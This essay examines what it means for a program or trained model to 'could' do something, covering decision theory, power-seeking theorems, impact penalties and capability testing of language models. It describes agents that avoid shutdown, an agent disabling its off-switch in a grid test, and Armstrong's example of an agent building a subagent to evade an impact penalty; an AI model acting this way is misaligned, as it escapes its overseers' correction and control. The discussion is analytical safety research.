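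That removes the apparent contradiction in the puzzle. The options a program compares come from a partial description of the world that leaves out the program's own rule for choosing. The full description includes the rule and has a single outcome. The program needs the partial description to apply the rule, so the one-future process uses the two-future theory. McCarthy also points out that the "results" the program compares are rough sketches of the world, detailed enough to rank, rather than complete states.

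In his 2000 paper, he had already written "I can, but I won't" as a formula, crediting the phrase to Sarah McCarthy, aged four. Under this formula, if an agent can reach one situation by some action, it won't take any action that leads to a worse one, although it still can. The formula combines a "can" that ignores preferences with a "won't" that follows from them.

Whether a machine has choices in this sense depends on what is inside it. Most programs for noughts and crosses compare moves. But the game has so few positions that a program could instead look up each one in a table and play the move listed there. It would play identically, but McCarthy says it would have no free will in his sense because it never considers an alternative. The two programs can do exactly the same things by the wire-cutting test. They also do the same things in every position by the could-given-preferences definition,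 though it is doubtful whether the table has any preferences to hold fixed.

Behaviour can still be evidence of which kind of program one is looking at. McCarthy proposes an experiment in which an ape moves a lever to send a prize through six baffles. Each baffle deflects the prize one of two ways, so there are 64 settings. If the ape practises on 32 of them and then handles the other 32 without more trial and error, it is reasonable to think that it predicts where the prize will go. An ape that had only memorised the right move for each practice setting would have no basis for choosing a move in the others.

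### Reachability

*Possibility and Could-ness* (Yudkowsky, 2008), a blog post in a series on free will, starts with how a planning program searches. Some of the first AI planners took a starting state, a goal and a set of actions, and looked for a chain of actions that led from the starting state to the goal. A planner that searches forward keeps a growing collection of states it has found a way to reach. For example, if a planner for a driver in San Jose has found a route to San Francisco and another from there to Berkeley, it can add Berkeley to the collection. Once the collection includes the goal, the planner has a plan.

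Yudkowsky calls the label on these states "reachable". The search has to start from the agent's own actions, so these get the label first. Other states get it if they would result from something already labelled reachable. For example, you can throw a rock, and a thrown rock would break the window, so you can break the window. He proposes that "I could do it" is what this label feels like to a creature whose brain runs such a search. "I could achieve X" then means "I could reach X by doing Y, if I wanted", and he regards "if I wanted" as the key phrase.

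A planner also rules out states that no available action leads to. Yudkowsky's example is a board with a missing square that has to be covered with dominoes. If you colour the squares alternately grey and yellow, every domino covers one of each, so a board with unequal numbers of the two colours can't be covered and you needn't try. He thinks that when people hear that the world is deterministic, they conclude that all their actions but one have been ruled out in this way. But determinism doesn't imply that the unchosen actions would fail, so it gives no reason to rule them out.

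The account seems to turn "could" into a fact about a person's search when it ought to be a fact about the world. Yudkowsky accepts much of this. He asks which arrangement of particles corresponds to "there are three apples on the table and there could be four", finds none, and concludes that possibility is in the mind, as he thinks probability is. Readers objected in the comments. Tom McCabe suggested that there could be a physical difference, since a table on which there couldn't be four apples might be wired to a bomb that goes off under the extra weight. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson pointed out that a person's search may never reach most of the things he could do, such as jumping off a cliff in a clown suit. A commenter called poke said that "it could if it wanted to" means only that a thing would behave differently if it were different, which is just as true of Mars and its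 orbit.

Earlier in the same thread, Yudkowsky wrote that "I could have chosen differently" does not require a different choice to have been physically possible, because it uses "a different sense of 'could'". That is right, but it doesn't deal with the bomb or the clown suit, which both suggest that the label can be wrong or missing. A driver who labels Berkeley reachable when the bridge is down is mistaken about the road, and someone who never thought of the clown suit could still have worn it. It seems better to say that the label is part of the search but is correct only if the state would really follow from the actions. That condition is about the world, and it is McCarthy and Hayes's "can", or a version of it with a deeper cut.

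The comparison with Mars also fails because you can change a planner's ranking and nothing else, and its search will then lead to a different action. Mars has no ranking to change, and moving it to another orbit would mean changing its position or velocity, so "if it wanted to" doesn't refer to anything.

### An agent that searches for proofs

So far the deciding program has used a description that leaves out its own rule for choosing. *What a reduction of “could” could look like*, a blog post by the pseudonymous cousin_it, presents a program that has a complete description, including its own code, and still compares its options, though one might expect it to find that all but one are impossible.

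The setting has two programs, an agent and a world. The agent outputs a number that stands for an action. The world runs the agent's code and returns a utility. The agent can read the code of both programs.

1. It searches through all proofs up to some maximum length.
2. It keeps every theorem of the form "if the agent outputs *a*, the world returns *u*".
3. When the search is over, it finds the theorem with the largest *u* and outputs the *a* that goes with it.

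The post tests the agent on Newcomb's problem, a puzzle in decision theory. The agent can take either a closed box alone or both the closed box and an open box containing $1,000. A predictor has put a million dollars in the closed box if it predicted that the agent would take only that box, and nothing if it predicted that the agent would take both. In the post's version, the world program runs the agent's code once to fill the closed box and again to see what the agent takes, so the predictor doesn't have to guess.

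Cutting wires gives no clear answer here. Under the definition in *Some Philosophical Problems*, we cut the wires coming out of the machine, but the definition doesn't specify whether two runs of the same code are one machine. If we cut only the second run and feed in the action ourselves, the contents of the closed box are already settled, and taking both boxes always brings 1,000 dollars more than taking only the closed box. If we cut both runs and feed the same action into each, taking both boxes brings 1,000 dollars and taking only the closed box brings a million.

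The proof-searching agent avoids the question. It finds short proofs that taking both boxes implies a payoff of 1,000 and that taking only the closed box implies a payoff of 1,000,000, so it takes only the closed box. One commenter asked what this method adds to replacing every run of the agent with a constant and trying each constant in turn. cousin_it admitted that it doesn't add much, except when the world contains a differently written program that provably gives the same output as the agent, such as a predictor's rewritten copy of it. Simple replacement would miss the copy, but the proof search would account for it.

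If the proof system is consistent, the agent never finds a proof of "if the agent takes both boxes, the world returns a billion," even though that statement is true. In logic, "if P then Q" is true whenever P is false, and the agent does not take both boxes. If the agent found a proof of the statement, it would take both boxes to get the billion. The world would then have to return a billion, but running the world program would show that it returns 1,000, so the proof system would have contradicted itself. The theorem the agent does act on has a true "if" part, because the agent makes it true by acting.

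The agent cannot make this reassuring argument itself, because it would have to prove that its own proof system is consistent. Kurt Gödel showed that a consistent system of this strength cannot prove its own consistency.

### Five dollars or ten

Consistency only prevents proofs that make an option look better than it is. The *five-and-ten problem* shows how a proof can make an option look worse. Suppose an agent can take either a five-dollar note or a ten-dollar note, and values each at its face value. This agent is less thorough than cousin_it's and stops searching once it has one theorem for each action. It happens to find "if I take the five, I get 5" and "if I take the ten, I get 0", so it takes the five. Both theorems are true, although the second is true only because the agent does not take the ten. There is therefore no contradiction, and no later event will show the agent that it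 went wrong.

Some agents can prove "if I take the ten, I get 0", even though that is obviously the wrong thing to say about a ten-dollar note. Let S be the statement "if the agent takes the five, it gets 5, and if it takes the ten, it gets 0". Suppose the agent first looks for a proof of S, and takes the five if it finds one. Then anyone who reads the code can prove that if S is provable, S is true. The agent would find the proof, take the five and get 5, and the claim about the ten would be true because the agent doesn't take it. By Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic, a system that can prove "if S is provable, then S is true" can also prove S. So a proof of S exists, and an agent with enough time to find it takes the five.

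The agent in cousin_it's post does better with the two notes because it keeps searching for proofs and also finds the easy one that taking the ten gives 10, the largest number on its list. A commenter on *What a reduction of "could" could look like* thought this agent would fail only in worlds so complicated that the proofs it needs are too long.

The same commenter showed that the problem recurs if the agent uses probabilities instead of proofs. Suppose the world returns 1,000 for action 1 and 5 for action 2. The agent uses a module that estimates how likely mathematical statements are to be true. The module assigns very high probability to the statements that action 1 implies a result of 1 and that action 2 implies a result of 5. The agent therefore takes action 2 and gets 5. Both statements turn out to be true, so checking the module's accuracy doesn't reveal the fault.

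The five-and-ten problem also shows why the "if" in could-if-willing can't be the logician's "if", which makes a statement true whenever its condition is false. The office program's preferences are fixed, so "the program ranks printing a house first" is false. On the logician's reading, the program could therefore print a house if willing, and so could anything else that doesn't want to print one. The definition instead has us put a different utility function into the formula for the program's behaviour and work out the result. An engineer could check that result by making the same edit and running the edited program on a test machine. The deciding program can't always use this method, because its question is what would follow if its own code, unedited, gave an output that it does not give.

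### What the repairs achieve

A counterpossible is a conditional whose "if" part is impossible. *Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings* addresses what "would happen" if a deterministic procedure selected an action other than the one it will select. One attempt uses proof search, and the other uses diagrams of what depends on what.

One repair for proof search is called "playing chicken with the universe". Before looking at any results, the agent searches for a proof that it will not take some action. If it finds one, it takes that action at once. In a consistent system no such proof can exist, because finding it would make it false. If the system could prove both "if I take the ten, I get 0" and "if I take the ten, I get 10", it could also prove that the agent does not take the ten, because the agent can't get both amounts. That proof can't exist, so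 the system can prove at most one of the two statements. The correct one, that the agent gets 10, is easy to prove, so the misleading one must be unprovable.

This rule solves the problem with the two notes if the agent can search far enough to find the clash. The agent must search through longer proofs when checking whether it won't act than when working out the results, or it may miss the step that combines the two theorems. The rule is also risky to build into a real program, because if a bug let the office program "prove" that it will not delete the archive, the rule would make it delete the archive.

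The diagram method is closer to the cut wires. One draws the agent's output as a point with arrows to everything that depends on it, then sets the output by hand and follows the arrows. Misleading theorems about the ten-dollar note don't affect the result, because the method never uses the fact that the agent will take the five. But someone has to draw the arrows, including, in Newcomb's problem, one from the agent's output to the predictor's copy, and the code of a large program doesn't list every other program that computes the same thing. Neither repair gives a general way to choose the right statements about an output the program never gives.

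Reasoning about *other* programs is even harder for the proof-searching agent, as cousin_it says in the post. An agent that can prove its neighbour will choose the left-hand door can also prove that if the neighbour chooses the right-hand door, the moon will fall down. The agent will test a promising theorem about its own output by acting on it, but it can't test a theorem about its neighbour this way because it doesn't control what the neighbour chooses.

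Copies also cause a difficulty for could-if-willing. Suppose the office tests a copy of every new program on a dummy archive, and gives permission to delete files only to programs whose copies leave the dummy alone. The office program passes and gets permission. It could then delete the archive if willing, because the definition changes only the program's utilities and keeps its situation, including the permission, the same. This answer is useful to someone who worries that an intruder will edit the program after the test. But a program that had wanted to delete the archive all along might well have failed the test. To find out whether such a program could have received permission, we need to change the copy's utilities too.

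### The program's "could" and the observer's

A program that is still deciding has to treat its own choice as open. Because it has not yet worked out what it will do, McCarthy and Hayes think it is right for it to count as possible anything that some sequence of its outputs would achieve. *Initial Thoughts on Dissolving “Couldness”* argues that a decision procedure cannot in general determine its output before returning it. If a program had a subroutine that always predicted its choice correctly, someone could add a line telling the program to do something other than what the subroutine predicts, and the prediction would be wrong.

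An observer does not have this problem as long as the program never receives the observer's prediction. The engineer who has read the office program's utility function can work out this morning's choice before the program does. If she sends the program her prediction, the prediction becomes part of the situation, and she has to account for that too.

How many outcomes an observer must treat as possible depends on what she knows and can calculate. McCarthy imagines three observers of a chess program. Superhuman Martians work out its next move from the electronics. Someone with less computing power gets the same answer by running the program on another machine. An ordinary chess player can only rule out the obviously disastrous moves, and may have to say that the program could make either of two remaining moves. The program itself treats every legal move as something it can do.

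Yudkowsky illustrates the two uses of "could" with a character called NonSuicidalGuy, who, because of how his mind works, will never choose to jump off a cliff. He could jump, in the sense that jumping is one of the actions he can consider, yet it is impossible that he will hit the ground. Yudkowsky warns that the two uses are easy to mix up, because someone who is still deciding usually gives each remaining option a small probability. He contrasts "I could have a heart attack at any time" with "I could have a heart attack any time I wanted to".

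Someone who reads a program's records can make the same mistake. Suppose an operator finds the line "could delete archive, score −5" in the office program's log of its deliberations. The line may alarm him, even though the program writes it every morning just before filing the report. It shows that deletion was one of the options the program scored. To learn whether the program might ever choose deletion, he has to look at the score and at what would raise it above 10.

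## Measuring what an agent could achieve

Suppose the office runs two programs instead of one, and neither can determine alone what happens to the archive. One program's log of its options then no longer shows what the system could do. Computer scientists who check such systems in advance can calculate both what the programs could bring about with the actions available to them and what they would bring about given each program's preferences.

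### Two players and one outcome

Logics of strategic ability describe what agents could achieve if willing. In the best-known one, alternating-time temporal logic, a formula states that a group of players has a strategy (a rule for choosing each move) that guarantees a result whatever the other players do. The formula doesn't include the players' preferences, and McCarthy and Hayes's "can" doesn't depend on preferences either.

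The second calculation, *rational verification*, uses the Nash equilibrium, a combination of strategies in which no player would do better by changing only its own. *Automated Temporal Equilibrium Analysis* (2020) describes a tool that takes a model of the system, a goal for each agent and a claim about what will happen. The tool checks whether the claim is true in some or all of the courses of events that the agents could produce by playing a Nash equilibrium. According to *Rational verification and checking for Nash and subgame-perfect equilibria in graph games* (2023), designers usually need a system to be correct only when the agents around it act in line with their own objectives.

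The two calculations give different results for the prisoner's dilemma. Two players each choose once, at the same time, whether to cooperate or defect. The first number in each cell is the first player's payoff.

| | Second cooperates | Second defects |
|---|---|---|
| First cooperates | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| First defects | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

The two players in a prisoner's dilemma could both cooperate if we count every pair of moves open to them, but not if we count only Nash equilibria. Each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, getting 5 instead of 3 if the other cooperates and 1 instead of 0 if the other defects, so mutual defection is the only equilibrium.

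If we change both 5s to 2s, the pair can still bring about exactly what it could before. Mutual cooperation is now an equilibrium, because a player who defects against a cooperator gets 2 instead of 3. Mutual defection is still an equilibrium, so the players cooperate in some equilibria but not all.

Changing the situation can have a similar effect. Suppose the players keep the original payoffs but play forever, and each cares about its average payoff. Each cooperates until the other defects, then always defects. A player who breaks the pattern gets 5 once and at most 1 in every later round, so its average falls from 3 to at most 1. Permanent cooperation is therefore an equilibrium. *On the Complexity of Rational Verification* (2022) turns this reasoning into a general method for such games. The method computes the lowest average to which the others can hold each player, then searches for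 a path on which every player gets at least that much.

An equilibrium also assumes that the players are right about each other. In the one-shot game with the 2s, a player does better by cooperating only if it thinks the other is more than 50 per cent likely to cooperate. If the first player thinks that chance is 60 per cent and the second thinks it is 40 per cent, the first cooperates and the second defects, which is not an equilibrium. Rational verification would exclude this outcome, although it could happen given the players' preferences. Rational verification therefore computes a narrow version of could-given-preferences that excludes mistaken beliefs about the other players.

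### Power as an average over goals

*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) proposes a measure of could-if-willing ability for a single agent. The paper uses a Markov decision process, a model with a set of states, a set of actions and the probability that each action leads from one state to another. A reward function assigns each state a number and serves as a utility function. A policy states which action to take in each state. The optimal policy collects the most total reward, with each reward multiplied by a discount rate γ between 0 and 1 for every step of delay.

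Let V*(s, R) be the total that an optimal policy for reward function R collects from state s. The power of the state is

POWER(s) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × the average of [V*(s, R) − R(s)],

where the average runs over reward functions drawn from some probability distribution. The formula subtracts R(s) because the agent has no control over the state it starts in. The factor at the front keeps the number from growing without limit as γ approaches 1.

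Suppose state A leads to three end states, X, Y and Z, while state B leads only to X. The agent stays forever in whichever end state it enters. Each end state's reward is drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1. From B, the agent goes to X and collects X's reward at every later step. The discounted sum of these rewards is γ/(1 − γ) times X's reward, and the factor in the formula cancels this multiplier. The power of B is therefore the average of one draw, 1/2. From A, the agent goes to the end state with the highest reward, so the power of A is the average of the largest of three draws, 3/4.

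An agent whose reward is 1 for X and 0 for Y and Z does equally well from A and from B. If going to A reduced its reward even slightly, it would go to B, the state with less power. The gap between 3/4 and 1/2 comes entirely from reward functions that rank Y or Z above X, and this agent's reward function does not.

The measure takes how well the agent would do if it wanted to maximize a given reward function, and averages this over a distribution of reward functions. The agent's actual preferences matter only if the distribution gives them extra weight. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that the result depends on the distribution. For example, if the only state with any reward is the one in which the agent is shut down, that state has the most power.

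The measure also overestimates ability by assuming that the agent finds the optimal policy. Turner and colleagues observe that some policy has you picking the winning lottery ticket, but you don't have the power to win the lottery. They suggest replacing the optimal policy with the best one the agent knows. Their example has five end states, two of which the agent can reach only by picking one particular action out of an astronomical number. With the same uniform rewards, an agent that acts at random scores 1/2, one that knows how to reach the other three scores 3/4, and one that knows how to reach all five scores 5/6. This version is closer to could-if-willing, which doesn't count success by luck.

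*Robustness and Resource Control* (Levinstein and Rushing, 2023) distinguishes three kinds of power. An agent has "goal agnostic" power if its position would serve many different goals, and "goal robust" power if it is well placed to achieve one fixed goal in varying circumstances. A traveller who carries taxi money in case the bus breaks down has goal robust power. An agent with fixed preferences has a reason to want goal robust power, but what provides it depends on the goal. Money helps with many goals, but not especially with becoming a monk. The third kind, which worries Levinstein and Rushing most, is control over resources that people need. Someone who could become king of the world but declines has a good deal of this power, though less than an actual king.

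### What most reward functions favour

Turner and colleagues then proved theorems about what optimal agents tend to do. In a simple case, an agent can either shut down for good or stay on and settle in one of three other states. The rewards 4, 3, 2 and 1 can be assigned to these four end states in 24 different orders. An agent that maximises its average reward shuts down in the six orders where shutdown has a reward of 4 and stays on in the other 18.

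The theorems generalise this count to every way of rearranging any reward function's rewards among the states. If one option offers a relabelled copy of everything that a second option offers, then, under certain conditions on how the states connect, at least as many rearrangements favour the first as favour the second. The proof pairs each rearrangement that favours the second option with one that favours the first, obtained by swapping the rewards of the matching states. Since shutting down leads to a single state that the agent can never leave, most rearrangements favour avoiding it. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022), a follow-up, raised the share from at least half to at least three-quarters in the original paper's main example. It also suggests that perhaps only one reward function in a million would make it best for Pac-Man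 to die at once.

These results are about what is optimal, and the option with more power isn't always optimal for more reward functions. Turner and colleagues give an example in which one action leads to a state with power 3/4 and another to a state with power 2/3. The first action is optimal with probability only 1/3, because it is a detour for most reward functions. They also caution that agents in real tasks often can't observe the whole environment and that trained agents are seldom optimal, so the theorems do not prove that a superintelligent AI would seek power.

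### One agent is not an average

In *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2024) objects that a result about many possible preferences supports few conclusions about an agent with particular ones. He separates the claim that power would help with a wide range of goals from the claim that a wide range of agents will pursue it. Money would help him with many goals, he writes, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the rule of law.

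Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, applies the point to the theorems. Suppose an agent can shut down, enter the left room or enter the right room. It values being shut down at 3, two states in the left room at 2 each and two states in the right room at 1 each, so it shuts down. Swapping the 3 with one of the 1s would give an agent that goes right. The original agent still shuts down because it acts on its own values, and Thorstad calls what it would do with rearranged values "motivationally inert". Similarly, most rearrangements of a decent person's values would count against helping an old lady across the road, but that is no reason to expect a decent person to mug her.

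Thorstad also doubts the counting, and imagines replacing the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states, such as counting sheep, that the agent can move around in but never leave. If Dreamland is big enough, the same theorem implies that most reward functions favour entering it. One response is to accept this, but then designers could make agents safe by telling them about Dreamland. The other is to say that a sensible agent would value all the sheep-counting states about equally. Thorstad has some sympathy with this reply, but it gives up the assumption that each state's reward can vary independently of the others, which is what made shutdown look unlikely.

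The second response still leaves a reason to expect many agents to avoid shutdown. People mostly give machines goals about things outside the machine, such as filing reports, and an agent that spends its time counting sheep files no more reports than one that is switched off. But this reason depends on what the goals are about, not on the number of states.

Gallow's *Instrumental Divergence* also averages over preferences but reaches more modest conclusions. He finds that even if an agent's desires are random, rational choice is biased towards leaving less to chance and keeping its present desires. There is also some bias towards having more choices later, because more plans begin by leading to more choices. But those plans also leave more to chance, and Gallow told a reader that he had no idea which effect would be stronger in a particular decision. He wants anyone who objects to how he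 spreads probability over desires to say which distribution they would use instead.

The bias towards keeping one's desires matters for agents whose preferences are supposed to be fixed. Southan, Ward and Semler (2025) argue in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* that instrumental rationality, the choice of good means to one's ends, doesn't require an agent to preserve its goals. If they are right, we can't infer from an agent's rationality that its preferences will stay fixed, so something else about how it works has to keep them fixed.

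The best reply to Thorstad is that the theorems are useful to observers who do not yet know an agent's preferences. Levinstein and Rushing make this point about goal-agnostic power in general. They think it matters for forecasting even though the agent doesn't care what the forecaster expects. Turner and Tadepalli conjecture, in a passage Thorstad quotes, that different reward settings would probably train different internal goals into an agent, so if most settings favour seeking power, most of the resulting agents will seek it. On this view, the rearranged values describe other agents that the same developers might have produced by mistake.

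This reply is right about which question the theorems address, but it needs an assumption about which mistakes are likely. In the earlier example, the agent can go to A or B. If X, Y and Z are equally likely to be its favourite, it has a two-thirds chance of strictly preferring A. If its designers wanted it to favour X and had a 90 per cent chance of succeeding, that chance falls to 10 per cent. Turner and colleagues accept that some rearrangements are likelier than others, since designers try to specify good rewards, but warn that harmless ones may still be hard to specify. Thorstad thinks designers deserve more credit. The language model GPT-4o, when asked to imagine that it was a superintelligent computer with the sole aim of curing cancer quickly, refused to consider giving everyone tumours to speed up the research. A model's answer to a hypothetical question is weak evidence of what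 it would do, but it counts against treating every rearrangement as equally likely.

### Penalising power that an agent would not use

Averages over other goals do affect an agent's behaviour if its designers write them into its reward. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019) do this in *Conservative Agency*, with a method called attainable utility preservation. Their worry is that designers will specify the wrong reward. A factory robot with a faulty reward might break expensive equipment before anyone can correct it. We can tell that this is bad without knowing the right reward, because broken equipment makes many goals harder to achieve, probably including the right one.

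The designers therefore give the agent a set of auxiliary reward functions besides its main one, R. For each auxiliary function, let Q(s, a) be the total reward the agent could collect if it took action a in state s and then did its best by that function. The agent maximises

R(s, a) − λ × (the sum of |Q(s, a) − Q(s, nothing)|) / (the sum of Q(s, nothing)),

where both sums run over the auxiliary functions and "nothing" means taking no action. The number λ sets the weight of the penalty. Suppose the office program has a single auxiliary goal, searching the archive. It could do this perfectly well after an idle morning and not at all after deleting the archive, so deletion costs it the full λ. If λ is 15, then on the morning of the spreading fault deletion scores 20 − 15 = 5. Filing the report scores 10, assuming that it doesn't affect searches, so the program now leaves the archive alone.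 It doesn't want to search the archive, but the fact that it could do so changes what it does.

The vertical bars mean that the agent is also penalized for becoming *better* able to achieve the auxiliary goals. Suppose it would be switched off if it did nothing. If it hid in the factory instead, it would stay able to achieve many things, and a penalty on losses alone would not apply.

Turner and colleagues tested the method in small grid worlds with randomly generated auxiliary functions, which contained no information about what the designers wanted. As few as five functions were enough to produce behaviour without side effects. However, the simplest version of the agent failed a test in which it had to leave its off-switch working. The agent would be switched off unless it disabled the switch within two steps. Suppose an auxiliary function gives a reward of 1 for every step the agent stays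 on, with γ at 0.996. Under that function, disabling the switch at once has a value of 250, and waiting one step has a value of 249 because the agent could still disable the switch at the next step. The difference is only 1, so the penalty for disabling the switch is small. The calculation valued waiting by what the agent could still do if willing, even though an agent that kept waiting would be switched off. Comparing the outcomes after several more steps of waiting corrects the error.

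*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) notes three practical problems with the original method. The method requires computing the best achievable result for every auxiliary goal, offers no principled way to choose λ, and gives no guarantee about how often the agent will violate a safety requirement.

### The robot that does not take orders

Stuart Armstrong's more basic objection is that an agent can pass its power to something else. Armstrong (2020), in *Subagents and impact measures, full and fully illustrated*, describes a grid with two buttons. The agent wants to press the blue one. Its penalty depends on how quickly it could press the red one if it tried, compared with how quickly it could have done so had it never acted. A short corridor to the blue button passes close to the red one, so an agent that takes it could press the red button sooner and is penalized. If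 the penalty is heavy, the agent takes a long detour.

But the agent can also assemble a second robot from parts lying nearby and program it to go straight down the short corridor. The penalty stays at zero even when the robot is right beside the red button, because the agent is still far away and has given up control of the robot. If the robot would obey a shout of "go south!", the agent could use it to press the button, and the penalty would return.

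The penalty changes only the first agent's goals and treats the robot as part of the surroundings, so it leaves out what the robot could do. Armstrong asks what including that would mean if the agent had sent a boulder rolling past the red button instead. It makes no sense to suppose that the boulder decided to go south, and a robot with a fixed program is no more able to leave its path. Unlike the boulder, a robot might have a utility function to change, as the office program does. But somebody would still have to define in advance which objects count as agents, which Armstrong thinks is very difficult.

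The penalty still has some effect. If the robot went to press the red button, the agent could get the red reward just by waiting, and the penalty would rise. The agent therefore has to build a robot that will not press it. Armstrong describes this as weakening a rule against having the power to do something into a rule against doing it. The agent can get the same result without a robot by disabling its own ability to turn while walking. It can then go down the short corridor itself, because it could no longer reach the red button even if it wanted to.

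These examples penalise only gains in ability. Attainable utility preservation also penalises losses, so the agent has to keep its ability to press the red button at the same level. Armstrong's solution is a robot that will press the red button if ordered to, but stays far enough away that it would take as long as the agent would have taken. Having many auxiliary goals adds many more such conditions, though Armstrong expects a highly capable agent to have more ways of meeting them too.

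## What it means for a trained model to have a capability

An engineer can find out what the office program could do if willing by editing its utility function and running it again. She can't do this with a large language model, a program trained on a great deal of text to produce text. Training sets the model's billions of parameters, or weights, which are numbers without labels such as "value of the archive". Testers therefore can't change only the model's preferences, so they have to change what they ask it and how they ask.

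In *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, Harding and Sharadin adapt the conditional analysis to machine learning models. Roughly, on their account, a model can do something if "trying" to do it would reliably succeed. They spend most of the paper defining "trying" in a way that doesn't depend on whether language models are agents.

### Queries and background conditions

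Before asking whether a model can do something, testers have to decide what would count as doing it. Harding and Sharadin call this decision an operationalisation construct, which consists of a set of test cases, or *queries*, and a condition for success on each. In their running example, the question is whether Kevin can tell Ming dynasty vases from forgeries. Each vase is a query, and Kevin succeeds if his verdict matches what the testers already know. For adding two-digit numbers, a query is a pair of numbers and success is giving their sum.

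A bad choice of queries makes the results irrelevant. If a model will mostly classify reviews of romantic comedies, a test that includes hardly any of them is a poor guide to how well it will do. A benchmark fixes the queries and a scoring rule so that researchers can compare results. Harding and Sharadin leave benchmarks out of their definition because most capabilities, such as organising a particular person's calendar, have no benchmark, and some, such as writing beautiful poetry, may never have one.

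Testers also have to decide what they are testing. A language model's core is a function that takes a list of words and word fragments, called tokens, and scores every token in its vocabulary. Other software cuts the user's text into tokens, converts the scores into probabilities and picks the next token, often partly at random. A company may also insert instructions before the user's first message and add filters that block certain requests or replies. Harding and Sharadin identify the model with the core function. They treat everything else as *background conditions*, like the lighting in the room where Kevin looks at the vases. These conditions include the prompting strategy, the rule that turns a query into an input. For example, it might turn the pair (23, 34) into "What is 23 + 34?" or many other sentences.

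### Luck, bad light and coincidence

The simplest test of an ability is to give the model one query under one set of conditions and count it as having the ability if and only if it succeeds. Harding and Sharadin use the faults of this test to derive three requirements for a better one.

The first is reliability. Suppose a program called UNIFORM ignores its input and picks every token at random. UNIFORM might give any reply that a language model gives, but it is able to do almost nothing. One success therefore proves little, and testers need to see successes across a range of queries. How wide that range must be depends on the capability. With hate speech, people may be concerned if the model produces it in any situation at all.

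An account of capability must also separate competence from performance, as the linguist Noam Chomsky did for speakers of a language. Kevin doesn't lose his ability to spot forgeries when he is distracted or the light is poor, although he makes more mistakes. Language models are very sensitive to their conditions. Their scores often rise when the prompt includes a few solved examples or asks for step-by-step reasoning, and changing how the text was split into tokens helped on one set of abstract puzzles. Since the weights stayed the same, it is natural to say that the testers had found a better way to bring out an ability the models already had.

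These two requirements suggest that a model can do X if it reliably does X under *some* set of background conditions. Harding and Sharadin think most people in machine learning work with this idea, which is close to Kratzer's "can" with the weights as the facts held fixed. They reject it because even reliable success may be a coincidence. Kevin might have memorised these particular vases, or he might be sorting them by wear when the forgeries happen to be the worn ones. Real models also succeed in these ways. BERT, an early language model, scored well on tests of whether one sentence follows from another, but largely by using shortcuts, such as answering yes whenever the two sentences shared enough words. When researchers wrote examples on which the shortcuts gave wrong answers, its scores fell. GPT-4 had memorised most of a standard set of questions about cause and effect. The third requirement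 is not to count successes like these, and to offer some way of spotting them.

### Three ways to answer 57

Suppose a user asks a model for 23 + 34 and it replies 57. Two other users ask the same question, but one first writes "Whatever I ask, output 57" and the other tells the model to output a random number between 50 and 60 whatever the question is. The model also replies 57 to both. All three replies are correct, but the model appears to have added the numbers only for the first user.

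Harding and Sharadin's definition, slightly reworded, separates them:

> A model can do X if, under some set of background conditions, it holds reliably across the queries for X that the model succeeds at X when the best explanation of its output is that it is directed at doing X.

For a model, being "directed at doing X" takes the place of trying to do X. A good explanation of a reply should predict how the reply would have differed if the question had been different, so testers can check the explanation by changing the input. If the model is adding, changing the numbers should change its answer, but changing only the wording should not.

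| Prompt | Reply if 23 becomes 24 | Reply if "+" becomes "plus" | Directed at adding? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain question | 58 | 57 | Yes |
| "Whatever I ask, output 57" | 57 | 57 | No |
| Output a random number from 50 to 60 | Any number in the range | Any number in the range | No |

With the second prompt, the answer stays the same when it should change. With the third, it usually changes when it should stay the same, since a model that is equally likely to pick any of the eleven whole numbers will give something other than 57 ten times out of eleven. Testers can also check the rival explanations. If they replace 57 with 12 in the second user's instruction and the model replies 12, it was repeating a number rather than adding.

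A model can try to do a task and fail. If a model answered 56 to 23 + 34 and 57 to 24 + 34, however the questions were worded, it would pass both checks, so it would count as trying to add and getting it wrong. Someone could instead describe it as succeeding at a different task, adding two numbers and subtracting one. Testers could redescribe any consistent failure this way, and if they were allowed to do so after seeing the results, no result would count against a model. This is a good reason for Harding and Sharadin's rule that testers must fix the test for trying in advance.

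Harding and Sharadin acknowledge several limits of the test. It can't distinguish two capabilities that would lead to the same behaviour in all conditions, as real understanding of a text and a very thorough use of word statistics might. For some tasks, such as translation, nearly any change to the input may matter, which would leave testers with no irrelevant change to make. Harding and Sharadin therefore offer the test as one way to apply the definition, and expect that researchers will sometimes have to look at the computation inside the model.

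### Why some outputs don't count

The definition leads to a procedure for evaluating a model.

1. Decide what counts as doing X and generate many queries.
2. Run the queries through the model under several sets of background conditions.
3. Apply the test for trying to each output, and discard the outputs on which the model did not try.
4. If there is a set of conditions under which the model reliably succeeds on the remaining queries, it can do X. If there is no such set, it can't.

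Step 3 can discard cases in which the model doesn't try without hiding bad results, because the definition covers only what happens *if* the model tries, and only cases in which it tries can show that to be false. Suppose a model gets 100 addition questions, attempts 40 of them, and answers each of the others with a poem. If 38 of its 40 attempts are right, its raw score is 38 per cent, but it succeeds 95 per cent of the time when it tries. The poems are no evidence about its arithmetic. Step 3 also removes correct answers that the model didn't work out, such as those it copied from the prompt.

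Counting only the questions a model attempts leaves a smaller sample. If the model had attempted only four questions and got all four right, its perfect record would be much weaker evidence of its ability, especially if it had picked the easy ones. Harding and Sharadin therefore warn against claims about what a model can do in areas where it tries on only a narrow range of queries.

The procedure also shows how this account differs from could-if-willing, which changes the agent's utilities but not its situation. Harding and Sharadin's testers change the situation until the model's outputs look directed at the task. But a prompt can supply information as well as motivation. Harding and Sharadin suggest that solved examples work partly by getting the model to attempt the right task, whereas asking for step-by-step reasoning makes a model that is already attempting the task more likely to succeed.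 If a prompt includes the key idea of a proof, the model's success shows what it could do with that idea, but it might have failed without it.

### The model that always refuses

Suppose a model learned the chemistry of a certain poison from its training text, and its developer then trained it to refuse questions on the subject. It replies to every such question with "I can't help with that." The reply stays the same when testers ask about a different poison, so it isn't an attempt to answer the question, and they discard it. If the model refuses under every set of conditions they use, they have no outputs left to assess.

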